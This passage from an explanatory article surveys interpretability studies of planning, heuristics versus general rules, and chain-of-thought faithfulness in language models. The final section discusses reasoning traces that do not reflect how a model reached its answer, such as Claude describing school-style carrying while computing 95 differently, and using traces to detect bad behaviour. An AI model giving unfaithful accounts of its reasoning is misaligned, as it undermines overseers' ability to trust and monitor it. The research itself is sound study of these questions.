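Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering changes the plan or only the next word. Given a prompt saying that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, Gemma-3-27B would normally answer "Now there are 3". With steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93 percent of attempts and went on to write "1" in 58 percent. When the researchers put "is" into the answer themselves instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". So for this question, steering must have changed the number the model was going to write, but it rarely did so on most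 of the other questions.

### The rabbit and the route through Texas

The best-known evidence of planning further ahead comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

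Anthropic's researchers found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had guessed that it was writing word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and so did the words before it, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. When the researchers injected "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a line ending in that word.

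*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes an experiment on two-step reasoning rather than planning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A model could also get from Dallas to Austin through a stored link, without the intermediate step. But when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, even if a direct link also played some part.

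These interventions are persuasive, but Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence for rhyme planning comes from a few examples. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiments, because Claude is a closed model.

### Does the rhyme shape the whole line?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. To change the rhyme, they weakened the features for its sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

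To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. If the model had written the steered line to set up that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

A possible explanation from the circuits is that the model writes most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause it to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. In a minority of couplets, the larger models planned ahead, but only by a few words. A feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active just before a phrase such as "in the night".

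Maar and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models, including several from the Qwen-3 family. They used ten groups of rhyming words and, as with the nouns, steered the models using average differences in activity. In most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. It often changed the words before the rhyme too. For example, Gemma2-9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

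The test for backward planning removed the couplet's first line and the last word of its second. The model had to finish a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every" with nothing in the prompt to indicate that it should rhyme. All the models produced a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. Lines written while the model was being steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

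The two studies' results differ partly because one test is more sensitive than the other. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the push, so their test can detect a small contribution. But it doesn't show whether the rhyme affected the whole line or only the last few words. After "bathed in a golden", the word "light" is likely without any further planning. Their positive result is therefore compatible with the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found.

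The poem's subject might also explain some of the effect. A first line that ends in "night" could lead to a second line about darkness, making "light" a likely ending even without any planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but the average activity for lines that end in "-ight" may also partly reflect their subject matter.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

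*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applied a stricter standard, testing both whether the rhyme is stored at the line break, as in Claude, and whether the model relies on it there. Probes could predict the rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. This was specific to couplets. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

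Patching gave a very different result. In one couplet, the first line ended in "fright", and the researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from the same line ending in "fear". When this worked, the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear". The table shows how often patching at each position produced the new rhyme for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
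|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In the other large models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but changing it barely affected what they wrote. In Gemma-3-27B, the information the model used moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads reproduced about 90 percent of the effect of patching the line break, while random sets of heads had no effect. The percentages are imprecise because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts each, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large for this to matter.

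Maar and colleagues saw much the same pattern. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The studies differ mainly in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues treat the activity at the last word as a representation of the coming rhyme, while Ma and Rui say the other models just rely on the word they have to rhyme with.

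Ma and Rui's caution seems right. After the patch, the model may behave as if the first line had ended in "fear". It could then rhyme with "fear" by looking back at that word when it reaches the end of the second line, without planning ahead. Information at the line break is better evidence of planning because the model has to put it there, but it could still be a copy of the sound to match rather than a choice of word.

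Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are stronger evidence because they stand for particular words. Maar and colleagues had less success with particular words in the open models. Steering towards "night" or "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

### Networks trained on games

Networks trained to play games provide a positive control for these methods, since good play often requires looking several moves ahead. If the methods never found a long plan in any network, failing to find one in a language model would be little evidence that it has none.

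Ma and Rui cite work by Jenner and colleagues (2024) on Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search over moves, but the researchers studied the network alone. In some positions, its choice of move depended heavily on its internal activity for squares involved in later moves. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban. They used probes to read from the network's internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and changing this activity changed its route. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

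Neural networks can therefore learn to look ahead without a built-in search, and probes combined with interventions can detect this lookahead. But the researchers knew what to look for, because a plan in these games is a sequence of moves on a board. Nobody has a comparable description of a plan for an essay or a proof. Each network also learned by repeatedly playing the same game, so the results don't show that language models look ahead in the same way.

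### How a reasoning model encodes renamed actions

Language models can also attempt Blocksworld, which has a clear set of actions. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on 300 four-block puzzles. They disguised each puzzle in 15 ways, for example by changing "pick up" to "attack". QwQ solved 96 percent of the puzzles with the usual names but only about a third with the first set of new names, typically after writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

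The researchers recorded QwQ's activity each time it wrote the name of an action. As QwQ worked through a puzzle, its encodings of the same action under different names became more alike, until the similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. Its encodings of different actions became less alike. The encodings also came to resemble those QwQ developed when solving puzzles with the ordinary names, so they seem to represent what an action does.

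To test whether this matters for solving the puzzles, the team took encodings from later in successful attempts and mixed them into an early part of the model's working on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was smaller. In the early layers, even random numbers helped, probably because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words. From layer 20 on, the refined encodings worked better than random numbers. Encodings averaged over all the sets of names worked best, which suggests that the useful part doesn't depend on particular names.

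The encodings are only part of the explanation. Subtracting them lowered accuracy just 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched encodings did. The model also kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers replaced its encodings of all the actions with a single one, so it must be able to recover the actions' meanings from elsewhere in the text.

Training in reasoning didn't create this ability either. The base model that Alibaba developed into QwQ showed nearly the same change, a little more slowly, when it read QwQ's written reasoning. The difference between the two models may be that QwQ writes enough text for the change to happen. Kharlapenko and colleagues couldn't confirm this by steering the base model, because it broke down on such long texts.

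QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent depending on the set of names. It did worst when the new names suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, it recognised the problem as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens, so its training data may have included a similar test. In obfuscation tests, random strings can therefore be a weaker disguise than misleading words.

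These results are evidence that QwQ doesn't depend entirely on familiar names. They don't show how it chooses the order of its moves, because a solver needs to know what each action does whether it searches or uses a shortcut.

### From a rhyme to a long plan

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solves Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks, may write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem. Its plan is probably partly in that text and partly in its internal activity, and none of the methods in these studies can trace a plan through both.

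Model size and access are further obstacles. A circuit usually explains one output on one prompt, and a researcher has to label its features. Hanna and Ameisen could trace circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, partly because few transcoders exist for larger open models. Patching takes far fewer resources, and Ma and Rui used it on a model with 70 billion parameters. For the leading closed models, only the developers and those they give access can use either method.

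Finding a plan in one task is also weak evidence of planning in other tasks. Qwen-3 looks ahead to choose between "a" and "an", but its planning in couplets is weak, and Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish. In Gemma2-9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan in one kind of case at a time, starting with those common in training, and have no single planning mechanism.

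They also suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, and a bad early choice can ruin the answer. This might lead reasoning models to plan further ahead internally, but they can write their plans down, which would reduce the need for hidden ones. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning increases internal planning by running the same interventions on a model before and after it.

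## General rules or collections of shortcuts

Someone who thinks every year divisible by 4 is a leap year will be right about every year from 1901 to 2099. The actual rule makes an exception for most century years, so only a question about a year such as 1900 or 2100 would reveal the mistake. Similarly, a model that answers accurately may have learned the rule behind a task, or it may have learned many partial rules that usually agree with it.

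Researchers can't tell a general rule from a collection of shortcuts by asking a model ordinary questions. They can instead look inside the model with the probes and interventions described in the previous section, or ask it about unusual cases.

### A network that learned a rule

The clearest example of a general rule comes from a very small network, with one layer where language models have dozens. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

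The network turns each number into the positions of five clock hands. Each time the number goes up by 1, the hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps around a circle of 113 steps. For the number 100, the slowest hand moves 1,400 steps, which is 12 full circles and 44 steps. For 50, it moves 6 full circles and 22 steps. Adding 44 and 22 puts the hand for the sum at step 66, the same position as for 37.

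The network stores each position as the sine and cosine of the hand's angle. To add two angles, it uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar identity for the sine. It then compares the sum with every possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between their hands, which is 1 if the hands point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It adds these cosines across the five hands and outputs the answer with the highest total. The table shows the totals for three possible answers to 100 + 50, assuming for simplicity that all five hands count equally.

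| Steps per number | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The slowest hand barely separates 37 from 45 because it moves 112 steps between them, almost a full circle. The hands that move 35 and 52 steps rule out 45.

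To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds greatly increased the network's error. Keeping only the five speeds reduced the error by 70 percent, so the network wasn't relying on some other method.

In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs and still failed on new ones. It developed the clock method over the next 8,000 passes, but its results on new pairs improved only when it began to lose its memorised answers. A network can therefore learn most of a rule before its test score improves. The training also penalised large weights, which favoured the clock method because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.

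*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work in which some networks solved the same task with a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and some used several methods in parallel.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any working.

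In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of its accuracy. Most respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers slightly more likely. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. When the correct answer is 158, for example, many neurons each make it slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer, though none of them computes it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

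They tested it by switching off all the neurons that respond to one pattern. On problems that fit the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent, a larger drop than on problems that didn't fit it. Accuracy didn't fall further because other neurons still contributed to the right answer. When the researchers instead switched off neurons for several of the patterns a problem fit, accuracy fell much further.

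On average, the problems the model got wrong matched more of its neurons' patterns than the problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a lack of relevant patterns. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. A collection of such patterns can fail on a problem for no reason that a person would notice.

Training also went differently than in the clock network. Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, the partial rules already accounted for most of the accuracy. Further training added more rules, and the researchers found no sign of another method that came before or replaced them.

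Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and propose that the models add using a version of the clock method. A helix combines a circle with a straight line, so it can represent both a number's position in a repeating cycle and its size. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to a position on the circle would respond to a repeating pattern in the numbers. But Nikankin and colleagues think an earlier trigonometric account of addition covers only part of the mechanism.

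The smaller Llama model receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method of carrying needs. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and some of its features respond to sums near 92. Another works out the last digit. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

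When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic problems. In one, an astronomical table lists a measurement that starts at minute 6. Earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicts that this one will end at minute 45. In another, Claude has to give the year of a journal's volume 36, which under the journal's numbering is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. So a partial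 rule can be quite general, because Claude applies this one wherever the text calls for the sum.

### The Othello network

Some tasks have a hidden state that the model must track, such as the position of the pieces in a game. In the best-known study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They didn't give the network the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. Using probes, they could read the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a board with a disc flipped, the predicted moves changed to match the new board.

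This is good evidence that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it. It doesn't show how the network works out the board or the legal moves. Nikankin and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the network uses many separate heuristics to do this. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) cites work in which the network failed to treat rotated or mirrored boards as equivalent.

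These findings are compatible. An Othello move is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, a line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. A network with a separate detector for every such line on the board would have a large collection of partial rules, but it would still identify the legal moves in every position.

### Taxi routes and an impossible map

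*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. In its example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A model with no information about the board could pick columns at random and still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

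Their own tests look further ahead and ask two things of a model:

- Compression: if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different positions, some continuation must be possible from one and not from the other, and the model should get these continuations right.

The models were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, with data covering 4,580 intersections. The compression test compares different routes to the same corner, such as north then east and east then north. If a model allows "north, north, west" after one route but not the other, it isn't treating the corner as one place. The distinction test compares different corners. Two corners might both have a street going north, but only one of those streets might continue for four blocks. A model with a correct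 map would allow four blocks north only from that corner.

The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all of their turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed able to read the taxi's location. But they did badly on the new tests. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by a model's directions, it had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also failed to find routes when the researchers added detours.

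The detours matter more than the strange map because they affect whether a passenger would arrive. A driver with a correct map can plan a new route from any corner, but a model that has mostly learned which turns follow one another on normal trips has less information to use after an unusual turn. Vafa and colleagues also found incoherence in models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles, so successfully editing one disc doesn't mean that a network represents the whole game consistently.

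### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and different colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on planetary orbits, and it predicted paths accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

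The test, called an inductive bias probe, gives a model a small amount of new information and examines how the model fills in the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law should extend a few facts about forces as the law requires. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the forces the model predicted, and the formula it found made no physical sense.

The model may still have learned general rules for orbits, similar to Kepler's laws, rather than only a collection of shortcuts. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his laws predict a planet's path without using the concept of force. The model lacked the deeper rule that would also answer a different question about the same planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data and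 that its cause is unclear.

### Operations and concepts in grid puzzles

The models in the taxi and orbit studies trained on only one kind of data. Mondorf and colleagues examined the internals of language models while the models processed the grid puzzles in ConceptARC-100.

They recorded each model's activity after it had read a task's three examples, then checked whether tasks with something in common produced similar activity. For instance, they compared one recolouring task with another and with a task that involves moving shapes. If the activity reflected the operation, it should be more similar for the two recolouring tasks. By chance, this would happen in 50 percent of comparisons.

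In layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with the same operation were closer 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for tasks that shared one of the benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside". Visual similarity can't explain most of the operation's effect, because the figure was still 71.6 percent when the comparison included only tasks with visually similar grids.

The model therefore represents "recolour" as something that very different puzzles share, which is more general than matching how grids look. But a solver also has to know which shapes to recolour, and tasks that select shapes in the same way were closer only 57.7 percent of the time. This could help explain why models often solve only some of a task's ten test inputs, though nobody has tested that explanation. Mondorf and colleagues say the link between these groupings and the models' answers is only correlational.

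Clear groupings don't guarantee good performance either. A small network the team trained from scratch grouped tasks by operation even more strongly, at 86.2 percent, but solved only 17.6 percent of the test inputs.

### Noughts and crosses after reinforcement learning

Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program could work out the best moves in all of them. After training, the models chose a best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and setup. Untrained models that had to use the same answer format did so in at most 8 percent.

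Inside the models, the training mainly made information already in the prompt more prominent, such as how far the game had progressed. Probes could read this information perfectly even before training. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained weakly represented and became no easier for the probes to read. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to use the prompt better but didn't develop higher-level strategic reasoning.

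One of their interventions weakens this conclusion. When they changed the model's middle-layer activity along the direction that represents whose turn it is, its chosen move stayed the same. Changing a late layer had more effect. When they replaced that layer's activity for one board with its activity for another board that had a different best move, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. So the most prominent information in the middle layers doesn't necessarily determine the move.

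They also recorded activity only at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. These recordings could have missed a model that compared moves in its written reasoning.

The moves themselves are better evidence that the models don't search reliably. In unfinished positions with at most two legal moves, looking ahead takes very little work, yet the best model chose correctly only 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for choosing legal moves at random. The same model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent when the prompt showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words.

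### When shortcuts amount to a rule

People use shortcuts too. Many would calculate 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, and nearly everyone has memorised the sums of single digits, as Claude has. People who use these shortcuts still understand addition, so finding shortcuts in a model doesn't show that it lacks a general ability.

Enough shortcuts can also combine into an exact method. If Claude's estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number within that distance of the estimate has the right last digit, so the two paths together always give the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but they doubt that any heuristic works for every possible result in arithmetic.

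Whether a collection of partial rules counts as the general rule therefore depends on how many cases it covers. Claude's two paths would not be enough for longer numbers. An estimate to the nearest thousand and a correct last digit still leave about 100 possible answers, so the model would need more paths for the digits in between. When a shortcut fails, a person can switch to a slower method on paper. Reasoning models can do something similar by writing out their working, but the models in the arithmetic study could not.

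### Cases that would tell them apart

A good test uses cases that the rule covers but that rarely appear in training. The table lists examples for the tasks in this section.

| Task | Ordinary case | More revealing case |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 36 + 59 | 4,738,266 + 1,261,739, where every column but the first carries |
| City routes | A common trip | The same trip with a street closed halfway |
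| Othello | A position from a normal game | A legal position that players almost never reach |
| Orbits | A planet's next position | The force on the planet |
| Noughts and crosses | Completing a line | A fork, where one move creates two threats |

A single mistake on a case with an unusual feature could be an ordinary slip, but mistakes caused by a missing partial rule should recur whenever that feature, such as a closed street near a particular bridge, appears. To tell the two apart, a tester would need many examples of each unusual feature, matched with ordinary cases that take as many steps.

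### From small models to the frontier

None of these studies examined a frontier model. The clock network has one layer, and the taxi and orbit models were not trained on language. Frontier models train on far more varied data. A consistent representation of a street would be more useful to a model that learns about streets from maps, travel guides and directions than to one that sees only lists of turns.

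A larger model could also rely more on shortcuts, because it has room for more partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism in Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so it persisted despite a nearly ninefold increase in size.

Tracing circuits may not soon show whether models use general rules or shortcuts, since a person needs hours to understand a circuit even for a short prompt, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. The tests that Vafa and colleagues designed avoid this work because they only use which continuations a model treats as possible. Researchers could give a frontier model thousands of routes through an invented city, without a map, then close some streets and ask for new routes. They could also check whether the model allows the same onward routes from a corner regardless of the route taken to reach it.

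## Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Anyone can read a reasoning trace, while tracing a circuit takes hours. How much the trace reveals about how a model reached its answer depends on the answers to three separate questions. Suppose a model solves the problem about Sophie's toys by writing 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 and 62 − 48 = 14, then answers 14.

- Is the trace valid? Yes, because both calculations are right and they lead to the answer.
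- Does the answer depend on the trace? If someone changed 48 to 50 before the model continued, a model that was using its working would answer 12. A model that wasn't using it would still answer 14.
- Does the trace state the real grounds for the answer? The model might have remembered 14 from its training data and added the sums because solutions usually contain them.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process behind the answer. Faithfulness concerns whether the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether the stated grounds are the real ones, but not whether the reasoning is valid. When Claude described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, the arithmetic was valid, but the model had reached 95 in a different way.

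### Right answers from irrelevant traces

Traces that run to dozens of pages of ordinary language are hard to check for validity. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models to write traces that a program could check. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, found the path. The record lists each square when A* adds it to the squares it might explore, and again when A* explores from it. A validator replays the record and rejects it if, for example, the search enters a wall.

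After training on 500,000 examples, one model solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7 percent of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The match is close, though Valmeekam and colleagues stress that it isn't perfect. The match was worse on harder mazes. A model trained on fewer examples solved 16.2 percent of mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, and only about half of those solutions had a valid trace.

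The researchers then shuffled the traces, so each training maze was paired with the record of a search through an unrelated maze. A model trained on these examples solved 83.3 percent of new mazes, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained on mazes and paths without traces solved only 10.0 percent. On another kind of maze, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on correct ones.

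Reinforcement learning didn't consistently make the traces more valid. When training rewarded only correct paths, the model with 56.2 percent accuracy improved to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. This supports the view of Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning is unlikely to encourage models to produce faithful traces.

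The maze results show that a trace can improve accuracy without being valid, but not that its content never matters. When the researchers shuffled only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share approached 100 percent. This may be because a model learns to ignore traces that are always irrelevant but can't identify the bad ones when most are right. The models had only about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although the researchers report similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same task.

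### Computing behind a row of dots

Irrelevant text might help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results. A longer trace therefore lets the model do more computation, regardless of its content.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested the extreme case by replacing the trace with a row of dots. One task was to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 10, and so do the second digits, which leaves a zero in both places. A tiny model reached 100 percent accuracy with the dots but couldn't solve the task without them.

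This task suits dots because it splits into independent parts. The model can add one pair of numbers at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third number completes any pair. The model learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions that split the work in the same way. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots. Large models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on ordinary test questions.

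Some newer models benefit from filler dots without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 short chains of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for a value such as 3da − 79. With dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31.1 to 61.0 percent and Kimi K2's from 18.4 to 36.4 percent. The gains were smaller on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21.1 to 24.1 percent. A large Qwen model didn't improve on addition.

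The researchers could read intermediate values, such as the two atomic numbers, from the models' internal activity at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually there but their total was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. To test whether the model used this activity, the researchers replaced it with activity from a similar problem with different values. On the equations, this changed the answer in 34.7 percent of cases, but to the other problem's answer in only 6.4 percent. The activity at the dots therefore affected the answer but rarely determined it alone.

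### How researchers measure a step's effect

A model may use some of the meaningful steps in a normal trace and ignore others. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They added "The final result is" right after the step and compared the probability the model gave to its original answer when the step was changed and when it was intact.

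They made the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The first comparison shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is right. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier working is wrong. The step's score is the average size of the two differences:

score = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|)

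The table applies this to two steps in a longer solution to the problem about Sophie's toys, with invented probabilities for the answer 14.

| Step | Earlier steps | Step intact | Step changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 + 9 = 48 | Intact | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 39 + 9 = 48 | Changed | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Check: 48 + 14 = 62 | Intact | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Check: 48 + 14 = 62 | Changed | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

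The addition has a score of 0.5. The check has a score of 0, because the model doesn't use it even when doing so could correct an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues found real cases in which a model wrote a correct check and then gave the wrong answer.

A step counted as having minimal effect if its score was 0.005 or lower. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, this applied to nearly 30 percent of the steps written by NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly affected its accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

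These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace is useless. In the test, the model has to answer immediately after each step, so an early step that only sets up later work can score very low. Removing steps from a finished trace doesn't fix this, because the remaining steps may already contain results the model got from the removed ones. A training experiment gives more convincing evidence that some of the text was unnecessary, at least for one model. The team trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces without the low-scoring half, and that model still solved 88 percent of MATH problems and used a third fewer tokens.

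### When a model needs to write

Other evidence shows that models sometimes need their written steps. Accuracy fell quickly when Zhao and colleagues removed the high-scoring steps, so the answers depended on at least part of the text. The maze model trained to give paths without traces did far worse than the others, but this is weaker evidence because irrelevant traces helped just as much as correct ones.

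Written working also has a theoretical advantage over dots, because a written result can become the input to another calculation, while dots let a model do more calculations side by side. Pfau and colleagues explain that a long enough trace should let a model solve some problems that dots can't help with, such as working out the final order of a deck of cards after a long series of shuffles, where each result depends on the one before. Brauer and colleagues saw a related difference in DeepSeek V3. With written working, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values formed in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more tokens.

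A trace can therefore be necessary for a computation without fully describing it. A person multiplying two long numbers may need to write down the partial products, but the page won't show which multiplications came from memory or why the person chose that method. Brauer and colleagues cite an argument that traces are most useful for detecting bad behaviour on tasks a model can't do without writing, because the reasoning is hard to hide there. The same logic suggests that traces reveal less about how a model answers easy questions, since it can answer those without them.

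### The hint experiment

To check whether a trace gives the real grounds for an answer, researchers need to know at least one of those grounds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. A model first answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with one, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If its answer changes to C, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the trace mentions that influence.

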